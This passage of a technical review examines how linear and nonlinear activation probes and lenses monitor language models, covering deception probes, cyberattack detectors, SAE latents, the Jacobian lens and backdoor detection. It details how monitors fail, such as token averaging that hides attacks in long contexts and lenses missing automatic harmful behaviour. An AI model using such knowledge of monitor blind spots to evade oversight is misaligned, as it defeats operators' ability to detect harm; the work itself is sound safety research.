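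Computation itself also creates directions that nothing uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine ten neurons that together approximate x², but three are enough to show the problem. The sum

ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t − 2)

equals t² at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2), although the three neurons' activations also vary in other directions. Nothing in the activations marks (1, 2, 2) as special. That information is in the output weights.

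Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that features found this way could mislead people who use them for monitoring. When a commenter wrote that their post contained no knockdown argument against studying activations, Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed and pointed to the "may be" in the title. Other commenters replied that researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching the output, and that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is useful even if it combines them differently. The post is mainly about methods that receive no labels, such as SAEs. Training a monitor on examples of the behaviour gives it information about the output that the activations alone lack, although it may still learn a correlate of the behaviour instead of a cause.

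Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a monitor uses with the features that affect a model's output. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true/false questions deceptively and studied an existing truth probe at layer 20. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by the inner product of each dictionary column with the probe's direction, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

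Removing latents that appeared on both lists from the activation changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only latents had more effect on the probe's score: removing them changed it by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared latents.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their effect on the answer. When they made the rankings on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe ranking also ignores how active each latent is. A selection that took activity into account changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the latents most aligned with the probe. This is good evidence that a large inner product with the probe's direction is a poor guide to what drives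 the answer, but it doesn't show that the probe predicts the answer poorly.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, the vectors for image patches containing objects affected the predicted count, but linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, probes could easily read the count from these vectors, but changing them had little effect on the prediction. A monitor on the last-layer vectors might still predict the model's answer quite well, because they contain the same count that determined the answer earlier.

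### Accuracy without a guarantee

The four premises concern all possible inputs, but a monitor's accuracy depends on which inputs it receives. In the XOR example, a monitor on a + b with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong only when both features are present. If both are present in 1% of inputs, the monitor is 99% accurate. If that share rises to half, accuracy falls to 50%, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed.

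An operator can measure performance on a given mix of cases without knowing anything about the later MLP blocks. Gao gives a statistical bound for false alarms. If the operator collects scores from m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the r-th highest, the share of all harmless cases that score above the threshold follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, which has mean r/(m + 1). The share is smaller if scores can tie. With 299 harmless cases and the threshold at the highest score, the operator can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

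The bound holds however nonlinear the model is, because it uses only the scores. But it requires the new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as the old ones. Under the same condition, an operator with enough independent examples of the dangerous behaviour could also bound the rate of missed cases. Attackers violate this condition by looking for inputs that the operator didn't sample, and a new group of users can violate it too.

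Theory does not yet guarantee that a linear monitor will predict behaviour. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that linear readouts have been surprisingly effective in many settings, but that this success doesn't explain why they should work in deep nonlinear models. The paper proposes an explanation based on the architecture. To give a monitor's operator a guarantee, a theory would have to show not only that a concept is linearly readable, but also that all inputs leading to a given behaviour, including untested ones, lie on one side of a fixed flat surface.

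Without such a result, high accuracy on test data doesn't rule out an input that leads to the behaviour without being flagged. The nonlinearity of MLP blocks also doesn't imply that a monitor's accuracy will be low, since a monitor for the same XOR model can reach 99% accuracy on one mix of inputs and 50% on another.

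## How linear monitors perform, and when nonlinear ones do better

Theory doesn't guarantee that linear monitors work, so operators have to judge them by tests. In recent tests, linear monitors have usually done well on data like their training data and worse, sometimes much worse, on other data. Nonlinear monitors tend to do slightly better, but they also do worse on data unlike their training data.

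### When the data change

Even a modest change in the data can worsen a probe's performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested standard probes on datasets related to their training data, without changing the model. A probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of only 0.63 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Probes trained on one of two datasets of harmful and toxic text and tested on the other averaged 0.78. The paper also tested probes that replace the activation with its similarities to a set of reference examples. These reached 0.75 on GSM8K but did no better than the standard probes on the harmful and toxic text.

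A linear probe can keep working after the model it was trained on is replaced. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests still work on models distilled from the original, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts has rotated. For transfer between different models, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that the simplest probes, which use the difference between the two class means as their direction, matched or beat logistic regression. This may be because logistic regression can exploit any small pattern that helps on its training data, including patterns that don't carry over to other models.

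Numerical noise barely affects probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that developers can train a probe on prompt activations at one batch size and precision and run it at another. Changing the batch size disturbed activations about eight times as much in bfloat16 as in FP16, which is consistent with bfloat16 having three fewer bits of precision (2³ = 8). The small effect on probes agrees with the tiny jumps that Islam and colleagues measured.

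*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more thorough tests on unfamiliar data. The team trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training set of about 8,000 examples. The six test sets contained quite different text, including medical records and requests involving software tools. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token had an average AUROC of 0.916.

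At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Out of a million conversations, the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and about 10,000 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter that uses little compute, with a larger model to check the uncertain cases. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes noticeably.

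Linear probes do better in some results on changed data. McKenzie and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who used linear probes to detect deception reliably across diverse datasets.

### Averaging over tokens

A monitor can also fail because of the way it combines scores from different tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 prompts, almost all of them short single requests. They set each threshold on separate validation prompts, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic, and then tested the monitors on several kinds of prompt:

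| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
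| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first monitor misses almost every attack in a long context because it averages scores over all the tokens, so a few harmful ones barely change the result. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. If an attack prompt of that length has 100 harmful tokens that score 4 each and the rest score −3, its average score is −2.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's.

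The second monitor also gives each token a linear score, but it keeps a moving average of the scores, giving the latest one half the weight, and reports the highest value the average reaches. It misses 1.7% of these attacks, compared with 99.1% for the first monitor. A single direction can therefore pick out the attacks, but the first monitor's averaging hid them.

Taking the highest value causes false alarms, however, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one. If each ten-token window in a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a 1,000-token prompt and about 9% for a 900,000-token prompt. Harmless conversations about security are also likely to contain a few tokens that look suspicious on their own.

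An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. With token vectors y₁, y₂, …, its score is

s = Σⱼ pⱼ (v·yⱼ), where pⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ).

The vector v scores each token and q determines its weight. McKenzie and colleagues use the activation itself as yⱼ, so the only nonlinearity is in the weights. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small MLP.

Even the more flexible attention probe missed 87.9% of the long-context attacks. If each of 100 harmful tokens gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 99.7% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 25% in a 900,000-token prompt. To prevent this dilution, Kramár and colleagues computed the weighted average separately within windows of ten tokens and took the highest one. This cut the misses to 3.0% with few extra false alarms on long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe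 on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much.

The best way to combine tokens depends on the concept. In the high-stakes test, a plain average did almost as well as attention, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A probe that used only the last token did badly.

### SAE latents as detectors

If SAE latents match a model's concepts, they might make better detectors than raw activations, especially when labelled examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

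The study tested whether adding these SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes improved results. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help with fewer examples or unbalanced classes, and in a direct comparison on noisy labels they did worse than logistic regression.

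An earlier positive result for SAE probes may have come from reading more tokens. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. On a subset of 60 datasets, letting the SAE probes use every token raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

SAE probes also often generalized worse than logistic regression when the data changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it didn't respond to the French phrase. An operator who trusted the label "mentions of living rooms" would have had no warning of this failure.

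Newer SAEs may be better. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) write that improved designs, including their own, have answered these objections. But they call their own gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark marginal, and they note that simple methods without SAEs can do very well on AxBench, a benchmark of concept detection and steering.

### Labels that track something else

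A probe can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the label. In one dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations relied on the same difference.

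Single words can have a similar effect. The high-stakes probe from McKenzie and colleagues flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". A classifier based only on word statistics did far worse on the same test sets, so the probe had still learned more than word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* argues that every new probe needs this kind of comparison, on prompts whose words don't reveal the label.

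*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes for truth failed on negated statements, perhaps because they had learned a correlate of truth. Negation reverses a statement's truth value, much as the instruction to lie reversed the answer in the XOR example. Training a probe without negations does not teach it to distinguish truth from such a correlate.

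Nonlinear probes don't solve this problem, because they can use the same shortcuts as linear probes and more complicated ones too. A less flexible detector may have an advantage when the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the majority answer from three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a standard grammar dataset. On those sentences, a single SAE latent matched the language models' answer more often than logistic regression did.

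### Nonlinear probes on the same activations

To find out how much nonlinearity helps, the probes have to read the same layer and combine tokens in the same way. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, made this comparison. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into one vector x and added higher powers to a linear probe:

s(x) = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ.

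Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further term takes an inner product with a learned direction uₖᵣ, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by a learned number λₖᵣ. The squared terms can compute the product of two features, because

ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4,

which, together with the linear part, is enough for XOR. The extra terms add many parameters. For Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 dimensions, the full polynomial has about 1.4 million parameters, roughly 257 times as many as the linear probe.

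Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first, freeze it, then fit the squared terms, freeze those, and so on, so the sum is a usable monitor after every stage. The monitor can therefore convert the score so far into a probability and stop early if this is clearly high or low, for instance above 0.9 or below 0.1. Otherwise, it adds the terms of the next power. On Gemma 3 27B, early stopping often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. However, if the linear probe is confidently wrong, the monitor stops before adding the terms that might correct it.

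The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. Oldfield and colleagues trained on about 69,000 prompts, used another 17,000 from the same set for validation and tested on a separate set of 1,700. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, as a percentage:

| Model and layer | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
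|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 32 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, layer 32 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

On the test set, the polynomial beat the linear probe by an average of 0.9 points. With 1,700 prompts, differences this small may be partly due to chance. The linear probe lost an average of 10.6 points between validation and test. The validation prompts were a random part of the training set, so most of this drop probably comes from differences between that set and the test set. For this task, the change of data mattered about ten times as much as whether the probe was linear or polynomial. However, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate on particular categories of harmful prompt.

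Nonlinearity seems to help more consistently in predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small MLP probes beat every linear baseline on trivia questions, in all three models and at every layer from the tenth on. The paper concludes that a single direction captures much, but not all, of the available signal.

The strongest linear baseline there was linear discriminant analysis, which uses the direction

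w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes and C is the covariance matrix of activations within a class. In 4,096 dimensions, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. The paper points out that a poor estimate of C can make a linear probe look worse than it should, and a nonlinear probe look better by comparison.

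Poorly suited training settings can have an even larger effect. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on 12 public datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues, also linear, had 0.944. The best nonlinear probes reached 0.975. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap between the linear probes to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. The logistic regression also read only the last token, which may explain part of the gap. The linear monitors in the Gemini test could probably have done better too.

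On one of these datasets, which concerns everyday moral judgements, nonlinearity does seem to help. Logistic regression scored 0.83 and the attention probe with an MLP scored 0.94. The earlier paper's result was 0.86, apparently from an attention probe without an MLP. If so, most of the improvement came from the MLP and only a little from reading more tokens, although the two papers also trained their probes differently.

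### A feature that no linear probe can read

The difference is much larger when a model stores a concept in a form that no linear probe can detect. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, released a small text classifier as a puzzle that shows this. The classifier turns a short text into a vector, passes it through five layers and reports eight features, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. After the second layer, linear probes detect seven of the features with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For countries, the linear probe scores 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small MLP probe scores 0.987.

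The classifier stores "country" along nearly the same direction as "food". Let t be the reading in that direction. A positive t means that the text mentions food, and a t close to zero, on either side, means that it mentions a country. The four combinations might have readings like these:

| Text mentions | Reading t | t² |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 2 | 4 |
| Food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A country only | −0.5 | 0.25 |
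| Neither | −2 | 4 |

No single threshold on t separates the texts that mention a country from the others, but a threshold on t² does. In the actual classifier, t² alone detects countries with an AUROC of 0.976. A polynomial probe could do the same with one squared term.

The result depends on the layer. The classifier detects every feature with over 95% accuracy, and its last step is a linear map followed by a function that turns each score into a probability, so a linear probe just before that step must be able to detect "country" as well. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent, although the puzzle is artificial and doesn't show how often language models store concepts this way.

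A linear monitor can sometimes work even when activations are arranged in an unusual way. For example, some models arrange the days of the week on a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear monitor could still detect Tuesday.

### Reading a direction and steering with it

A direction that is good for reading a concept can be bad for steering the model, even if the model uses the concept. In the earlier example, a model stored "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and the direction (1, −0.75) read "cat" without interference. Adding that reading direction to the activation has a side effect, because

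(1, −0.75) = 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8),

with the coefficients rounded. The step adds 1.56 units of "cat" but also removes 0.94 units of "happy". To add only "cat", the step has to follow the storage direction (1, 0). If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the difference between the two class means gives exactly that direction.

Inference-time intervention, a steering method described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, uses the accuracy of logistic regression probes to choose which attention heads to alter. One version then steers along the difference of class means.

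Steering can also fail because later layers barely use the direction, as in the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. But an experiment on one prompt can't show that a direction is useless, since one of Anthropic's two "green" features affected the answer about colour codes but not the one about grass. Noroozi and colleagues set aside the one-third of directions in Gemma 2 2B with the smallest average effect on the final layer, but they likewise caution that these may still carry meaning and may matter in some contexts.

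The monitor's own score can't show whether steering has worked, because adding αw to an activation raises the score w·x + b by α‖w‖² whatever the later layers do. Testing only one step size could also easily lead to the wrong conclusion, since a moderate step may stay on an activation plateau while a longer one crosses its boundary.

Sometimes what a probe reads from a model's activations can also be used to steer the model. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied cases in which models mix up which obligation belongs to which entity in a text. A probe decoded an answer from the activations, and whenever that answer differed from the model's output, the researchers pushed the activations towards the decoded answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, without using the correct answers. On six models, the probe also detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, even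 when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed.

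## Readouts that account for what later layers do

Probes learn from labelled examples, without using information about how later layers process an activation. An operator could instead get that information from the model itself. In a linear network y = Mx + c, the matrix M gives the right direction for any output score. A nonlinear network has no single M, but several methods provide a substitute for it, and others replace or restrict the nonlinear blocks.

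### The averaged Jacobian

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed using the average Jacobian as M. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector of token t after layer ℓ and h_final,t′ is the vector of token t′ at the end of the model. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions because attention can carry a change to later tokens.

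To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces all the remaining layers with J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer.

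Apart from the final normalisation, each token's score is the inner product of h with a fixed vector, the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. The J-lens is therefore a set of linear monitors, one per token. It improves the choice of w but still uses the same w for every input.

### What averaging hides

The two-neuron step has a gain of 20 at 5% of inputs and 0 at the rest. The average gain is 1, but no input has that gain. A readout that uses the average underestimates the response on the step by a factor of 20 and predicts a response at all other inputs, where there is none.

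The average Jacobian can also miss a feature completely. Suppose t is always between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. Every input is then on a flat part of the function, so the average derivative is zero. A monitor based on the average Jacobian would give t no weight, even though a threshold at t = 0.5 would always correctly predict whether the output is 0 or 1.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the average is a good choice. If the activations follow a normal distribution and f is the map from activation to output, then

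average Jacobian = Cov(f, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

which is the slope of the best linear fit. For other distributions the two can differ. With t uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope of the step is 1, but the best linear fit has a slope of about 1.5. Even the best slope W* leaves an error, because no linear map can reproduce curvature. In Qwen3 8B, both problems became smaller in layers closer to the output.

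Yan and colleagues add the squared errors from the two sources, but the second is an error in a slope and needs to be weighted by the spread of the activations. With Σ = Cov(h), the total should be

(error of the best linear fit)² + ‖(W* − J_ℓ)Σ^½‖_F².

Their formula leaves out Σ, so it is only correct when Σ is the identity matrix.

### Tests of the J-lens

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

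The lens vectors also carry much of a concept's influence on what the model reports. A combination of 16 lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. Swapping that combination for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the representation did so in 5%.

These experiments test whether a direction influences the output, not how often a monitor on it would be wrong. The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the lens vectors that represent character counts didn't move the line break. When the prompt asked for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer.

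Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the lens could miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had made the behaviour automatic. The lens could also miss a plan whose key concept has no single-token name. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review but don't claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

The tuned lens trains a linear map plus a constant at each layer to match the model's final predictions. The J-lens was better than the tuned lens at finding hidden intermediate steps such as "spider". But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

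### Replications and criticism

Anthropic published invited commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes a replication of several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. His team needed only 25 prompts to compute a usable average. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely report others, and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

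Nanda also suggests why the J-lens and the tuned lens differ. Linear regression learns what usually follows from an activation, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off much of that later processing, so it shows what the activation contains now. This helps someone who wants to read the model's intermediate steps, but it may be a drawback for an operator who wants to predict behaviour, because the later processing partly determines it.

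In a failed replication on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Anthropic's own result for next-token prediction, so it is weak evidence against the J-lens. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five positions further ahead, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later tokens. Using 150 passages instead of 30 didn't help. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage, where activations are often extreme, improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but this was still far worse than the logit lens. The replication didn't test hidden intermediate steps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

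One small test that comes closer to monitoring used a version of Qwen2.5 7B that sometimes follows a hint without mentioning it. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out cases, against 0.690 for a classifier that only counts words. The difference was smaller than the margin set before the test, so the lens has not yet shown a clear advantage over reading the transcript. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on GPT-2 Medium, found that checking a small set of words with the lens adds almost no overhead while a model generates text.

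### Attempts to improve the average

A few pairs of positions account for most of the average Jacobian's size. Yan and colleagues found that using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens noticeably better at finding intermediate concepts.

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each one. It then combines the eight averages into a single matrix per layer, with weights chosen so that the lens finds known intermediate steps in practice questions. This could give more weight to clusters where the derivative is informative, but because each layer has only one matrix, each word still has one fixed direction there. A lens that kept all eight matrices and chose one according to the activation's cluster would be nonlinear, and might suit a monitor better.

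Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the J++-lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared the weights of a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with those of the original model and translated the main directions of change into words. A word that named the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. When training had penalised the backdoored model for behaving differently on ordinary text, the lens was much less useful for comparing activations on that text.

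Noroozi and colleagues use the averaged Jacobian to filter activations before training an SAE, discarding the one-third of Gemma 2 2B's directions with the lowest average gain. Probes limited to a few coordinates did better on the filtered activations in one benchmark, but filtering made little difference on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. When the probes used the SAE's latents instead, filtering helped only in some settings, mainly when the probe could use very few latents.

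The discarded directions still matter to the model. Running the model on only the filtered activations recovered 92–95% of the loss increase caused by setting the activations to zero. A filter based on average gain would also discard the feature t in the example where every input is on a flat part of the step.

### The derivative at the actual input

An operator can avoid averaging by computing the gradient g(x) of a behaviour score F at the current activation. If a feature has strength z and direction a, gradient times activation estimates its contribution to F as

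z (a·g(x)).

This is how much F would fall if it changed linearly as the feature was removed. Gurnee and colleagues point out that many methods rely on such derivatives, including attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another.

The estimate can be badly wrong on a plateau. For the two-neuron step, the true effect of t is the difference between the outputs at t and at 0:

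| t | True effect | Gradient times activation | Average slope times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.52 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

At t = 0.8 the output depends entirely on t having crossed the step, but the local slope is zero. The average slope reflects that dependence better, even though it mispredicts the effect of every small change.

Integrated gradients, which Fillingham and colleagues use to rank connections between SAE latents, average the slope along the path from zero to the current value. For t = 0.8, multiplying the exact average by t gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, the method samples the slope at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points (0.08, 0.24, 0.40, 0.56 and 0.72) all miss the step and give an effect of 0, while ten points give 1.6.

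Plateaus are also a practical concern in large models. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. For most mixtures, a gradient with respect to the mixing proportion would therefore give little information about what decides between the two.

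### An exact linear map for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes how the derivative treats the model's nonlinear parts, so that multiplying the resulting matrix by the input reproduces the model's output almost exactly. The method works on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

A SwiGLU neuron shows how this works. Its output is Swish(p·z)(q·z), the product of a gate and a value. The detached Jacobian treats the gate as a constant:

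D = Swish(p·z) qᵀ, so Dz = Swish(p·z)(q·z).

If p·z is 3 and q·z is 10, the output and Dz are both 28.6. The ordinary Jacobian also includes the change in the gate, and multiplying it by z gives 61.2.

The ordinary Jacobian is the right one for predicting the effect of a change. If p·z rises to 3.05 and q·z stays at 10, the output rises by 0.54. The ordinary Jacobian predicts this almost exactly, but the detached one predicts no change because it holds the gate fixed. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, the two Jacobians are the same wherever the derivative exists.

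The word "locally" in Golden's title is therefore easy to misread. The matrix is exact at one input and need not be accurate at nearby inputs. Exactness at one input is also easy to achieve, since for any function f and nonzero x,

[f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖²] x = f(x).

Golden's matrix is more informative than this one because it comes from the model's own weights and gates, and can show how the parts of an input combined to produce an output. But a monitor would need to compute a new matrix for every input, and could do so only after the model had processed that input.

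### Simpler replacements for MLP blocks

Training makes a transcoder's outputs match an MLP block's on ordinary text, but the two may still respond differently to a change in input. For example, if t is always 0 or 1 in the training text, ReLU(t) matches the two-neuron step perfectly. But ReLU(t) has a slope of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the step does not.

Researchers therefore need to test replacements by perturbing them. Anthropic did this in 2025 with replacement models, which use transcoder features in place of all the MLP blocks. For a given prompt, these models keep the original attention weights and normalisation factors fixed and add back the transcoders' errors, so their output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. When the researchers perturbed an activation in both models, the responses agreed less well the more layers the perturbation passed through. As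 with the detached Jacobian, an exact match on one prompt does not guarantee a match on nearby inputs.

Jacobian SAEs keep the original MLP block and make the derivatives between its input and output latents sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* reports that MLP blocks are approximately linear in these latents, which would make the derivatives useful for larger changes too. Fillingham and colleagues tested the method by removing the weakest connections and measuring how much the predictions changed. In a very small transformer, Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better overall than ordinary TopK SAEs, with better results in the two middle layers but worse results in the first and last. The method works only across a single MLP, so it can't follow a feature through the rest of the model.

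### MLP blocks with an exactly quadratic output

A bilinear MLP is a SwiGLU block without the Swish function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that its output along any direction u is exactly

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where x is the block's input and Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights and u, with eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ. For SwiGLU, this form was only an approximation for tokens with massive activations. Here it holds for every input.

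The effect of a change δ follows directly:

(x + δ)ᵀQ(x + δ) − xᵀQx = 2xᵀQδ + δᵀQδ.

The first term is the change the Jacobian predicts, and the second is the entire linearisation error. If every eigenvalue has absolute value at most 0.5, a step of length 0.1 produces an error of at most 0.005 for any input. A monitor before the block could also compute exactly what the block will write along u. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, it could do this using the squares of a few inner products.

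Pearce and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that outputs "true" if a picture resembles either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. This is like detecting |t| > 1, which no single threshold on t can do. One eigenvector captured nearly the whole computation, because the square of the input's projection onto it is large in both cases. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

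Bilinear models reached the same loss as SwiGLU models in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data. To use them, developers would have to train new models or convert existing ones. The simple formula also applies to only one block. Each block can double the degree of the polynomial, so 24 blocks could produce a polynomial of degree 2²⁴, or about 17 million, even without attention and normalisation.

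### A shallow model of many layers

Deep causal transcoding approximates many layers at once. It starts with the average change Δ(θ) that a vector θ, added at one layer, causes at a layer ten or more layers later. It then fits a shallow network to this change:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ σ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ.

Each vᵢ is a direction the later layers respond to, uᵢ is the direction of their response, and αᵢ is its strength. The method assumes that the layers in between behave mostly like many simple circuits in parallel, with only a small error from deeper interactions.

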